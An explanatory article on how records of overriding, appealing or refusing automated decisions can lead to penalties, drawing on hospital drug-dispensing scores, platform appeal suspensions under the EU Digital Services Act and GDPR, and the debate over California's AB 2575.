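# Penalties for People Who Override, Appeal or Refuse Automated Decisions

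## How a record of contesting can become a penalty

An automated decision system is software that issues a score, classification, recommendation or decision about a person or a case. Hospitals, delivery platforms, lenders and welfare agencies all use such systems. People contest the results when, for example, staff override a recommendation, customers ask for a review or couriers refuse a job, and the software usually records that they did. This contest record is useful because disagreement is one of the few signs that a system has made a mistake. It can also lead to a penalty, which is any worse treatment that results from the record, ranging from dismissal or a closed account to fewer job offers or closer checks.

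Nurses in many American hospitals take medicines from an automated dispensing cabinet, which normally releases a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. In an emergency, the nurse can override the lock. A May 2024 software update from Bluesight, described in its *New Features* notes, added a count of those overrides to each nurse's risk score at hospitals that turn the option on. The score is meant to find drug diversion, the theft of medicines by staff. The company's illustration shows a sample employee with two overrides, one in 18 dispenses in one department and one in 24 in another. Clicking on either department opens the stored events.

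### What each kind of contesting leaves behind

An override is a decision to go against a system's output, made by a person working with that system. A caseworker who changes a computed risk level is a clearer example than the nurse at the cabinet, who bypasses a lock rather than a prediction. Overrides often leave detailed data because the software requires an explanation before it continues. In Ohio SACWIS, the state's child-welfare software, a caseworker who applies a mandatory policy override must tick a reason and write an explanation of up to 2,000 characters before anyone can approve the assessment. Financial firms use similar tools to rate the risk of new customers. The tool described in KYC360's *Risk Override* stores the reason, time and user for each override and lists the changes in a table.

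An appeal is a request by the person affected that someone review a decision, such as a platform's removal of a post, a freeze on a seller's account or a lender's refusal of a loan. On platforms, people often appeal through a link in the violation notice, which fills in most of the data automatically, according to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, whose members moderate online services. The platform can then count a person's appeals and store their dates, outcomes and any text the person wrote. These counts depend partly on how easy it is to appeal. When an appeal takes one click, many more people try it, even with little chance of success, while a longer form deters people who expect to gain too little to justify the effort. Someone with six appeals on a one-click service may be no more quarrelsome than someone with one appeal elsewhere.

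Refusal means declining what a system assigns or offers, such as a delivery job, a shift or the use of an AI tool. The record of a refusal can consist of only the offer, the time and the fact that the person declined. A platform uses such records to compute an acceptance rate, the share of offers that a person accepts. A courier who accepts 30 out of 40 jobs has a rate of 75%, whether they declined the other ten because of low pay, a dangerous road or a strike.

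### From log entry to consequence

Bluesight documents its product, ControlCheck, in enough detail to trace an override from start to finish. More than 1,500 hospitals were using ControlCheck in 2025, according to Bluesight's *2025 Diversion Trends Report* (2025). Some of them may not score overrides, because the override count is optional.

ControlCheck starts with an event log that combines purchasing records, cabinet transactions, health records and personnel data, and links each drug withdrawal to a named person. It then turns these events into metrics that it feeds into a model. Each metric compares a person with colleagues in the same role and department, by default over 30 days.

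Bluesight's *Frequently Asked Questions for Analytics* explains that the software averages a person's metrics into a single score and fits a distribution to see whose average is anomalous. To calculate the average, it multiplies the person's score on each metric by that metric's weight, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the weights. Two metrics, which track unaccounted-for drugs and trends in medication use, carry five times the weight of the others. If there were ten metrics, overrides would make up one eighteenth of the average, which is too little to flag anyone on its own but enough to push someone already near the threshold over it.

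Whether a user's score is red depends on other users' scores. Bluesight's help page *IRIS Worklist* says the software scales its Individual Risk Identification Scores (IRIS) so that the top 1% of users are red, which means a hospital with about 200 users should expect at least two. It adds that when nobody is an extreme outlier, someone "with slightly unusual behavior" can turn red. In another of the company's examples, a nurse anaesthetist has no red metrics but gets a red total because a cohort of about 70 colleagues scored even lower. A hospital where nobody steals will therefore still produce red scores, and each one is a false flag, a case in which a system marks an honest person or a correct act as abusive or wrong.

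A red score puts the person in a queue marked "Needs Review". A human reviewer examines the metrics and chooses among three outcomes: no actionable concern, failure to comply with policy, or suspected diversion. If the reviewer suspects theft or cannot rule it out, the hospital should open a case and gather evidence. The process treats an override as a reason to investigate, never as proof. But closer checks are themselves a mild penalty, and even when the reviewer finds nothing, the person's card in the software still shows the number of completed reviews.

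A hospital can look for drug theft without counting overrides. *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics* (Knight, May and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative model. Its candidate inputs include late disposal of leftover drugs, doses that nobody charted as given, and gaps in the chain of custody, but not overrides. The researchers labelled the most unusual 2% of transactions as high-risk, so the model's 96.3% accuracy measures agreement with their own rule rather than success in finding thieves. A more direct test used old data containing 22 confirmed cases, and the software raised its first alert a median of 74 days before the hospitals detected the theft. Several of the researchers worked for Invistics, which sells the software, and an early alert is much less useful if many honest staff also trigger one. Still, the result gives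 hospitals a serious reason to monitor staff, and the model achieved it without treating overrides as a warning sign.

### Four routes to a penalty

The cabinet score is an example of the direct route, in which the contest record is itself an input to a score or rule. Content moderation has a similar practice. According to the TSPA guide, platforms seldom automate appeals, but one use of automation is to reject appeals from users who have abused the appeals system. The guide also says that people who appeal usually sincerely believe they did nothing wrong, and that blatant bad actors rarely appeal. A rule against abusive appellants therefore applies to a mostly sincere population, and a loose definition of abuse would catch many honest people.

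An organisation that leaves contest records out of its model can still penalise contesters through a proxy (a measure that stands in for another), such as acceptance rate. If a dispatch program gives the best jobs to couriers with high acceptance rates, couriers who strike or refuse unsafe work will fall in the ranking, even if the program has no variable for either. Disputes over such rankings have reached the courts. In credit scoring, a proxy can be far removed from what it stands for. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, cite a complaint by American regulators about a card company that rated customers' credit risk partly on whether they had paid for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs. Defenders of scoring reply that a rich enough set of data corrects for any one misleading item. Citron and Pasquale answer that outsiders cannot test this while the formulas stay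 secret. Correcting for a refusal also requires the person's reason, which often nobody recorded.

The way an organisation records errors can also penalise reviewers, though less visibly. An organisation that wants to measure its reviewers' mistakes often doesn't know the right answer in each case, so it counts disagreements with the system's output as errors. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. A careful reviewer overrides it 12 times, correctly in 8 cases and wrongly in 4, and misses the system's other 2 mistakes. That reviewer makes 6 real errors, but the log records 12. A colleague who accepts every output makes 10 real errors, and the log records none. If appraisals or staff retraining depend on the log, the better reviewer is penalised. If the log is also used to train the next version of the model, the 8 correct overrides are treated as noise.

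A case from nursing suggests how a record of overriding an alert could count against someone. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, refused to give intravenous fluids to a patient after an AI system raised an alert for sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. The patient had a dialysis catheter, and Hart feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. A physician stepped in and ordered a drug instead. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, which reports the case, does not mention a log entry or any discipline. But an accurate entry, such as "alert raised, fluids not given", would have made a sound clinical judgement look like a lapse.

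By contrast, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong but followed it and drew the patient's blood. The test was negative. Beebe said that overriding the alert required a physician's approval and that a mistaken override could bring discipline. *Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a 2023 Wall Street Journal story, reports that the hospital disputed this account. The hospital told the Journal that the protocol was a recommendation and that nurses faced discipline only for something "blatantly against standards of care". Whichever account is right, fear of discipline was enough to make Beebe comply, and a log of overrides would not show that a nurse had spotted the system's error.

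In the last route, a manager or reviewer opens the file, sees a history of contesting and draws a conclusion from it. A hospital reviewer using the software shown in Bluesight's *IRIS Worklist Dashboard* can see a named nurse's scores for the past six months on one screen, along with earlier reviews, cases, colleagues' notes and a button for putting the nurse on a watch list. On some platforms, the people who decide appeals can see the appellant's history. Five failed appeals may well make a reviewer less patient with the sixth. Yet TSPA points out that appeals often go through the same tools, and sometimes the same reviewers, as the original decision, so a single mistake can account for all five failures.

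Contesting goes straight into a score only if somebody decides it is a bad sign, but the other routes need no such decision. A platform may reward high acceptance rates simply because it wants food delivered quickly, and this affects strikers even if nobody thought of them. An auditor may count disagreements because no better measure is available. The reviewer with the long file may be trying to be thorough. An investigator would find no hostile motive in any of these cases, which matters because laws against retaliation often depend on why an employer acted.

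### Why the law invites contesting

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them where they are necessary for a contract, where the person has explicitly consented, or where a law authorises them. For contract and consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards. Under guidance quoted in PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, the human reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the outcome, and should assess "all the relevant data". That guidance leaves open whether a person's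 earlier appeals are relevant data. Article 22(3) also has no rule about what an organisation may later do with the fact that someone contested a decision.

The EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine) and stop the system. Under Article 14(4)(d), they must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. Not all workers outside the EU can do this. National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% reported that AI had prompted them towards choices they thought bad for patients. Within that group, only 17% could override the algorithm freely, 34% needed permission and 31% were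 not allowed to override it at all. Article 14 would give such nurses' European counterparts the means to override, but it does not regulate how employers treat them for doing so.

Nor does it apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets two new dates:

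- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes;
- 2 August 2028 for systems classed as high-risk under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law.

A system on the market before its date does not have to meet the new duties unless its design changes significantly.

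### Three views of the record

Lawmakers have thus encouraged people to contest decisions but left largely open what organisations may do with the record. One view is that contest records are fair evidence of abuse or error, and that an organisation may weigh them like any other conduct. A second is that contesting should never count against a person, because people will stop using a right or carrying out a duty if they are penalised for it. A third is that organisations should keep the records and study them for the system's mistakes, but be barred from using them against individuals.

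Much of the disagreement is about facts. If people who often appeal or override are cheating or mistaken more than others, even after accounting for everything else known about them, ignoring the record means missing some of that cheating and error. If overrides mostly correct the system, and people override less once they know someone is counting, using the record leaves more of the system's mistakes uncorrected. It also matters how often organisations penalise contesters in practice, and whether an organisation that logs names can keep the log from the people who write appraisals.

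## The view that contest records are fair evidence of abuse or error

Fraud teams, platforms and managers who treat contest records as evidence usually start from the burden of review. An appeal takes seconds to file, but a trained person may need several minutes to decide it. Facebook received roughly 3.8 million complaints about closed accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Meta (2025). Platforms cannot leave all of this work to software, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires online platforms in the EU to handle complaints free of charge and under the supervision of qualified staff.

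Baseless appeals make honest appellants wait longer. Suppose a team can decide 1,000 appeals a day and honest users file 700. If one seller runs a script that files another 400, the backlog grows by 100 appeals every day. If the team closes the script's appeals unread, it can keep up with the other 700.

Repeated appeals also give people more chances to benefit from a reviewer's mistake. TSPA warns that unlimited appeals make a platform more likely to restore content that breaks its rules. If reviewers wrongly restore such a post 5% of the time and each review is independent, ten appeals give it a 40% chance of being restored.

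Published waiting times only modestly support the argument about queues. Meta reports a median of 0.9 hours for deciding complaints on Facebook and Instagram. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) gives a median of two days for Google Maps and under a day for the other services listed. The companies may be quick because they keep abuse down, or because they spend very little time on each appeal.

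A platform can also limit repeat complaints without judging anyone's history. Google Maps and Google Play do not accept them from any user. However, this makes a careless rejection final and does little to stop a person from filing thousands of separate complaints.

### Scoring people who report posts or return goods

Fraud teams also argue that a customer's history can reveal a pattern. A shop cannot tell whether a single parcel went missing after the courier marked it as delivered. If the same customer reports eight missing parcels in a year, while others in the building report none, the shop has a reason to look more closely.

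Facebook applied similar reasoning to people who report false news. In August 2018 the Washington Post revealed that the company had begun rating users' trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one. Tessa Lyons, the product manager in charge of fighting misinformation, told the newspaper that people often reported stories as false because they disagreed with them or wanted to harm a publisher. Facebook therefore compared users' reports with the verdicts of outside fact-checkers. Users could gain influence over later decisions if their reports matched those verdicts, and lose it if they reported true and false stories indiscriminately.

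Facebook did not disclose the formula or say whether every user had a score. It denied keeping a single, centralised reputation score and described the system as a defence against people who flag news indiscriminately. Little about the score has become public since. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. This would remove the outside verdicts the 2018 system relied on there. The section on misuse in Meta's report for early 2025 does not mention a score for people who report posts.

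The 2018 design's one real strength was that someone outside Facebook judged whether a report was right, so a user could build a good record by disagreeing with Facebook's own moderators. But a user with a low score received no warning and had no obvious way to correct it.

Retailers score people who return goods, some with software from The Retail Equation, an American company. The cashier scans the customer's identity document, and the software compares the return with the customer's earlier ones by factors such as frequency and value. It then recommends that the shop accept the return, warn the customer or refuse. Vendors such as Riskified offer online shops similar checks on refund claims. They link accounts through details such as addresses, devices and payment cards, so opening a new account does not necessarily erase a customer's history.

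The industry's loss figures are large, but they come from organisations with an interest in the problem. The National Retail Federation, an American trade group, and Appriss Retail, which owns The Retail Equation, estimated that return fraud cost American retailers $101 billion in 2023, or 13.7% of the value of all returned goods. In 2025 the federation and Happy Returns, a company that handles returns for retailers, put fraud at 9% of returns. The difference may reflect changes in method as much as changes in fraud. Both figures also depend on retailers' ability to recognise fraud, and can include returns by honest customers whom retailers wrongly suspected.

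Returns are an imperfect comparison for appeals, since most people who return a coat are not contesting a decision. A customer contests one by asking for a review after the software refuses the return. If the shop counts that request as another sign of abuse, an error in the original score can lead to more evidence that appears to support the score.

### The employer's case for counting overrides

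Managers make a related argument about staff. Suppose hospital software checks drug doses, and an independent panel finds that 98 of every 100 warnings are correct. One doctor overrides 50 of 100 warnings. At most two of those overrides can be right, so at least 48 are wrong. If the hospital ignored this pattern, it would leave patients exposed to a danger it could easily have found.

The hospital might also have to pay for the harm. In many legal systems an employer is liable when employees negligently injure someone in the course of their work. A hospital that had a log of the doctor's overrides and never looked at it would have a weak defence if an injured patient sued. Once the postponed duties in Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act apply, organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The override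 log is one way to check that competence.

But the example depends on the panel's independent judgements and on the 98% figure holding for that doctor's patients. A kidney specialist may see exactly the people for whom a standard dose warning is wrong, and so have good reason to override it far more often than colleagues do. Liability gives the hospital a strong reason to examine the overridden cases, but it does not justify disciplining the doctor solely for the number of overrides.

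### Suspensions under the Digital Services Act

EU law partly supports the platforms' argument. Article 23(2) of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to suspend the processing of notices (reports of illegal content) or complaints (appeals to the platform) from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must warn the person first and may suspend processing only for a reasonable period.

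The word "manifestly" sets a high bar. According to recital 63 of the Digital Services Act, it must be evident to a layperson, without any substantive analysis, that the notice or complaint is unfounded. A user who loses a close argument about satire should not meet that test. Platforms must also assess each person's case individually, and Article 23(3) lists the minimum they have to consider:

- the number of manifestly unfounded notices or complaints in a given period;
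- their share of everything the person submitted in that period;
- the gravity of the misuse and its consequences;
- the person's intention, where the platform can identify it.

Considering the share of mistaken notices protects people who report a lot. A charity that files 1,000 notices about hate speech, 20 of them plainly mistaken, has a much smaller share of mistakes than a person who files 20 notices and gets every one wrong. Article 23(4) also requires platforms to publish their misuse policy in their terms and conditions, with examples of what they take into account and the length of the suspension.

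Google's *Misuse Policy* tells people who receive a warning to change how they report, because further notices of the same kind will probably lead to suspension. According to Google's transparency report, the company closes a suspended person's requests without assessing them and sends an automatic reply. A suspension can last up to six months. The report tells suspended users to appeal by post, but the policy page tells them to reply to the suspension email.

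The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that platforms must publish the number of suspensions they impose for misuse. The totals for 2025 vary widely, partly because companies count different things. Google suspended 67 users for unfounded notices in the first half of the year, when it received almost 1.7 million notices. On Google Shopping alone, it suspended 40,355 users for unfounded complaints. Meta wrote that it had no volumes to report for Facebook in either category, which could mean that it suspended nobody or that it did not keep count.

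Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports of the very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for the second half of 2025. They reported about 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints, more than nine in ten of them by YouTube.

| Service | Period in 2025 | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | January–June | Users suspended for unfounded notices | 67 |
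| Google Shopping | January–June | Users suspended for unfounded complaints | 40,355 |
| Google, several services together | January–June | Users suspended for unfounded complaints about legal removals | 3 |
| Ads on YouTube | January–June | Appeals suspended | 114,362 |
| Ads on Google Maps, Play and Shopping | January–June | Appeals suspended | 19,607 |
| Facebook | January–June | Suspensions for unfounded notices or complaints | No volumes reported |
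| YouTube | July–December | Suspensions for unfounded complaints | 1,516,915 |
| All other very large platforms | July–December | Suspensions for unfounded complaints | 137,389 |
| All very large platforms | July–December | Suspensions for unfounded notices | 438 |

Maynard concludes that platforms suspend far more people for junk appeals than for junk reports. But YouTube's figure of 1.5 million probably counts appeals, not people. In the first half of the year, Google stated that YouTube did not restrict users' ability to complain, and the only suspensions it listed for YouTube were of appeals about advertisements. If YouTube kept that practice, a single advertiser could account for thousands of the 1.5 million.

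*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the EU's public database of moderation decisions and found inconsistencies at all eight. YouTube, for example, reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, while the database held 170,000. The researchers advise caution in using the data, though they did not study suspensions for misuse. The suspension counts show that some companies use Article 23 heavily, but they are too inconsistent to rank the companies by strictness.

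### Excessive requests under the GDPR

Article 12(5) of the GDPR guards against misuse by allowing an organisation to charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act when a person's requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive. Repetition is the main example of excess, and the organisation must prove that the requests meet this standard. The rule covers requests under Articles 15 to 22, so it applies to the right to contest an automated decision under Article 22 as well as the better-known right to see one's own data under Article 15.

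In Brillen Rottler, a case about access to data, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered how far the rule goes. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), describes a man living in Austria who signed up for the newsletter of a family-run German optician and asked to see his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters that described him as someone who systematically subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He said his request was legitimate and sought at least €1,000.

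The court ruled that even a first request can be excessive. The organisation must show that the person wanted to artificially create the conditions for a compensation claim, rather than to learn about the processing of the data and check its lawfulness. Publicly available information that the person had made many requests to various organisations, followed by compensation claims, may help prove that intention. Other relevant circumstances include why the person provided the data and how soon the request followed. The court left the dispute itself to the German court in Arnsberg.

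The title of DLA Piper's *CJEU rules that a single DSAR can be refused as abusive* (2026) states the most striking part of the ruling (a DSAR is a data subject access request). datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive* stresses instead that the threshold is strict and that organisations will find it hard to meet in practice.

Brillen Rottler is the clearest legal support for the view that a person's history can count against them. The court allowed an organisation to look beyond its own files and consider how someone had behaved towards other companies. But the history it described included repeated demands for money, and it served as evidence of a purpose that the organisation still had to prove. Someone who sends many access requests because many companies hold their data would not fit that description. The ruling also concerns the refusal of a request, and gives no general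 permission to lower the person's credit score or close their account.

### Who decides that an appeal is unfounded

In a platform's complaint system, the company that made the disputed decision also judges the appeal. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that EU users can turn to under the DSA, checks whether a platform applied its own rules correctly. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. In 2,907 decisions where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

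These cases are a small, self-selected group, so the figure is not an error rate for all moderation. The centre also did not set out to study people whom platforms had suspended for misuse. But the result shows that a platform can reject a user's position and still be wrong by its own standards. In one case, Facebook removed a picture by a Czech photographer of artistic nudes, although both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required. The photographer went to the centre in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture the following March. Someone who photographs nudes will probably face more wrongful removals than someone who posts landscapes, and so will have more reason to appeal.

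A correct rejection does not prove bad faith either. Appeals Centre Europe agreed with the platforms in 1,193 of the cases it reviewed, and people can lose such cases because they misunderstood a rule. Some may not have known which rule they had broken. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a DSA complaint about YouTube that users often cannot tell why a platform suspended an account or removed a post. Without that information, they have little chance of writing a persuasive appeal, and a reviewer may mistake a vague, repetitive one for spam.

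Outsiders can find it hard to check a finding of misuse, as Google Shopping shows. Almost all the users whom Google suspended for unfounded complaints in early 2025 were on this service. Yet Google overturned 71% of the automated moderation decisions on Shopping for which it closed user appeals in the same period. The suspended users may have been an unusual minority who sent hundreds of identical complaints. Some reversals may also have followed new information from the merchant, in which case the original decision was reasonable. Google does not report how often the suspended users had won earlier appeals or how many of the suspensions it later lifted. Those figures would help show whether the users were misusing the complaints process or persistently contesting decisions they had reason to dispute.

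The case for using the record is much stronger when the evidence does not depend on the contested decision. A platform can show that a script sent 5,000 identical appeals in an hour without deciding whether any was right. In Brillen Rottler, the optician relied on a public pattern of compensation claims, and a court made the final decision. Facebook's 2018 score used outside fact-checkers. By contrast, a retailer that counts refused returns, or a platform that counts rejected appeals, is partly counting its own decisions.

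Suspension also makes later mistakes harder to find. Once Google stops assessing a person's requests, a valid one gets the same automatic reply as a baseless one, so the record cannot show that the person was right. This may harm someone other than the sender. For example, a user who has sent dozens of absurd notices may eventually report a real threat against a neighbour, and under Google's procedure that notice could go unread for up to six months.

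## The view that contesting should never count against a person

A seller who risks suspension for appealing, or a nurse who expects a warning for the next override, has a reason to accept the system's decision even when it is wrong. Nurses' unions, gig worker groups and scholars of due process (the fair procedure an authority owes people before acting against them) want to remove that reason. The strictest version of their view is that an organisation may punish theft, negligence or fraud, but may never hold an override, appeal or refusal against the person who made it. The scholars mainly defend the right to challenge a decision, while the unions also want a ban on retaliation.

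### A right that people can afford to use

The due process argument starts from rights such as the one in Article 22(3) of the GDPR:

1. People should be able to contest automated decisions that seriously affect them.
2. They can use that right only if using it does not leave them worse off.
3. A penalty based on a contest record leaves them worse off for using it.
4. Organisations should therefore not penalise people on the basis of contest records.

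Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, defend the first premise for the United States, where proposals for regulating AI had focused on system-wide measures such as audits. They want individuals to have a right to contest decisions as well, modelled on due process. An audit might show that a lender's software wrongly rejects 2% of applicants, but a rejected applicant still needs a way to show that her own rejection was wrong.

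Citron and Pasquale reach a similar position by examining credit scoring. They want people to be told about scores that harm their chances of getting credit, jobs or housing, and to be able to challenge them. Scoring systems would keep audit trails of the correlations and inferences behind each result. Neutral experts could inspect these trails if the formula had to stay confidential. Citron and Pasquale base their case on the values behind due process, such as accuracy and participation. They do not claim that American law already requires all of these protections, since constitutional due process binds the government and credit bureaus are private companies.

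Their criticism of secrecy also helps explain why people may hold back from contesting decisions even where no penalty exists. They describe a borrower who cannot find out whether paying off an overdue debt will raise her score. A seller who doesn't know whether an appeal will count against her faces similar uncertainty. Suppose a marketplace wrongly charges her £200 and she has an even chance of winning an appeal, which makes the appeal worth £100 to her. If she believes there is a 5% chance that the marketplace will respond by closing her account, which is worth £3,000 to her, her expected loss is £150. She will let the charge stand, even if the marketplace never closes accounts over appeals. This favours a simple public promise that appeals never count against people, because she cannot easily judge the risk under a rule that they count only in bad cases.

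Citron and Pasquale also suggest that licensing bodies could keep scores from including especially sensitive facts, such as a person's presence on a data broker's list of rape victims or AIDS patients. A ban on counting appeals in scores would extend that protection to things people have a right to do.

California recently gave health workers a new right without adding protection against retaliation for using it. According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), a law signed in September 2026 ensures that doctors and other licensed staff can use their own judgement when AI plays a part in patient care. The same day, the governor vetoed AB 2575, which would have barred employers from retaliating against health workers who override such tools. National Nurses United called the veto "a green light to discipline nurses", in a release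 carried by Targeted News Service. That overstates the effect of the veto, which left existing employment law unchanged, but nurses who fear for their jobs may not use the new right much.

Gig worker groups can use the platforms' own terms to argue against penalties for refusing jobs. Platforms commonly class couriers and drivers as independent contractors, who are supposed to choose their own jobs. California's Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020, lets app companies treat drivers as contractors only if, among other conditions, drivers don't have to accept any particular job to keep access to the app. A driver who keeps access but gets worse offers after each refusal has much less freedom than this condition suggests. Contractors also tend to have fewer other protections. California's new limits on using AI to fire or discipline workers no longer cover contractors, and the bill lost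 its appeals process before it passed, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026).

A platform might reply that it rewards couriers for accepting jobs and punishes nobody. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a chapter about contracts that move disputes into automated systems, argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic human rights, even if they are projected to be better off on a utilitarian calculation. But the case for treating the refusal of a delivery as a basic right is weak. A courier who declines a job because it pays badly is not correcting an error, and the platform has a fair interest in finding someone who will collect the food while it is hot. The due process argument fits better when the courier refuses a dangerous route or a job that the software assigned by mistake.

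The second premise is also too strong. People who sue in England usually risk paying the other side's legal costs if they lose, yet they still have a usable right to sue. But that rule is public and applies after an independent judge has ruled, whereas a contest record can count against someone who was right, by an unknown amount, at the discretion of the organisation they challenged. The argument is therefore strong against hidden penalties and penalties for justified challenges, but it does not rule out a modest, published charge for a plainly baseless request, such as the fee the GDPR allows.

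### When one appeal helps hundreds of people

A second argument concerns everyone else whom the system's errors affect:

1. When someone exposes an error, much of the benefit goes to other people.
2. The person who contests bears the effort and any penalty alone.
3. People contest less when it costs them more than they personally gain.
4. Too few people will therefore contest even without a penalty, and a small penalty can prevent a challenge worth far more to the group.

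Suppose a delivery app has the wrong location for a hospital entrance and wrongly deducts £10 each from 200 couriers for lateness. An appeal takes £6 worth of a courier's time and has an 80% chance of success. The expected refund is £8, so the courier gains £2 on average by appealing. If a successful appeal leads the platform to repay everyone, the expected refund to all 200 couriers is £1,600.

Now suppose appealing moves a courier slightly down the queue for jobs, at an expected cost of £3. Each courier would lose £1 on average by appealing, so the penalty deters them all and the group misses out on £1,600 in expected refunds. Even without the penalty, each courier might wait for somebody else to appeal first.

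The imbalance is greater for overrides, because a nurse who stops a harmful treatment usually gains nothing personally. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, makes this point central to the union's case. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, she calls nurses "the last line of defense" for patients and says they catch errors every day that would otherwise reach the bedside. Many nurses act out of professional duty without any reward, but an employer that penalises overrides is relying on them to put that duty ahead of their own interests.

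The couriers' example works only if the platform looks for a common cause after it loses an appeal. If it refunds only the courier who complained, the other 199 gain nothing. Baseless appeals also cost others money. Suppose one in 1,000 appeals reveals a shared fault worth £1,600, and each appeal costs £2 to review. The platform then spends £2,000 to find the fault, so more appeals of the same average quality would do more harm than good unless they also corrected enough individual mistakes. Overrides can hurt other people too, as when a nurse ignores a good warning and the patient suffers.

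The argument therefore supports keeping any penalty for a well-founded challenge small, though it doesn't show that every challenge should go unpenalized. But a penalty based on how often someone has appealed is a crude way to discourage bad appeals, because it also falls on the courier who found the faulty location.

### Blame for overriding and for obeying

Liz Ortega, the California legislator who wrote AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that health workers were in a "double bind". They risk retaliation if they override a system and blame if they follow it when it is wrong. As an argument against penalties, this runs:

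1. An employer may discipline a worker for overriding a system.
2. An employer, court or licensing board may blame the same worker for following the system when it is wrong.
3. People who act reasonably on what they know should not face punishment whichever way they decide.
4. Employers should therefore not discipline workers for overriding.

The California Nurses Association's fact sheet *A.B. 2575* (2026) sets out the union's full case. Workers may fear discipline, poor performance ratings or changes to their workload if they depart from automated guidance. Yet they often know too little about how a tool works or what data it relies on to evaluate its advice properly. If a patient is harmed, the developer and the hospital can try to shift responsibility onto the clinician who was "in the loop".

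Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts made a similar case at a Senate hearing in October 2025, when he introduced the Right to Override Act. MeriTalk reports that he spoke of nurses who could not override software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away", and of health workers sanctioned for disagreeing with an algorithm. *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), published by his office, adds that workers need to know they will not lose their jobs for such disagreements. The union and the senator describe the problem in general terms, but the news site STAT has reported specific allegations of discipline at naviHealth, a company that manages care for insurers.

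*AB 2575* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, describes a case that shows the danger of obeying an algorithm. A nurse on a telephone advice line followed a protocol an algorithm had suggested and told the patient the problem was benign. The patient actually had pneumonia, acute respiratory failure and kidney failure, and died several days later. The committee took the case from the bill author's background materials and does not say whether anyone blamed the nurse.

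In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, even with little control over what it did. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human protects the reputation of the technology. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although an indicator light had made a valve appear closed when it was stuck open.

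An override button can make this worse, because a hospital can point to it as proof that the nurse was in control. If pressing it could have gotten her fired, she had less control than the hospital claims.

Still, professionals often face blame in both directions. A surgeon can be negligent by operating or by failing to operate, but that is no reason for hospitals to stop judging surgeons. An employer could, without contradiction, expect staff to follow good advice and reject bad advice. This becomes unfair if staff cannot tell good advice from bad, or if the employer counts overrides without checking whether they were right.

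The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone, because an employer could end the double bind another way, by ordering nurses to obey the system and accepting all the blame when it fails. That would protect the nurses but expose their patients to every error in the software. The March 2026 version of AB 2575 protected workers whether they overrode a tool or followed one that their employer had approved, so fear of discipline would give a nurse no reason to prefer either course.

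### Careless overrides and sound tools

Hospitals object that a rule like this would shelter bad clinicians. David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that the association reads AB 2575 as leaving a clinician whose override harmed a patient "insulated from remedial actions". Outside medicine, the same rule could shelter fraud. A customer who repeatedly made false reports of missing parcels could demand a review of each refused refund, and the shop would have to ignore the pattern of demands.

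The association and its allies also told the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment that clinicians already keep full oversight of AI tools, and that health workers who will use a tool help review it before it is deployed. The first claim weakens their case against the bill. If clinicians are already free to reject the software's advice, a hospital gives up little by promising not to punish them merely for doing so.

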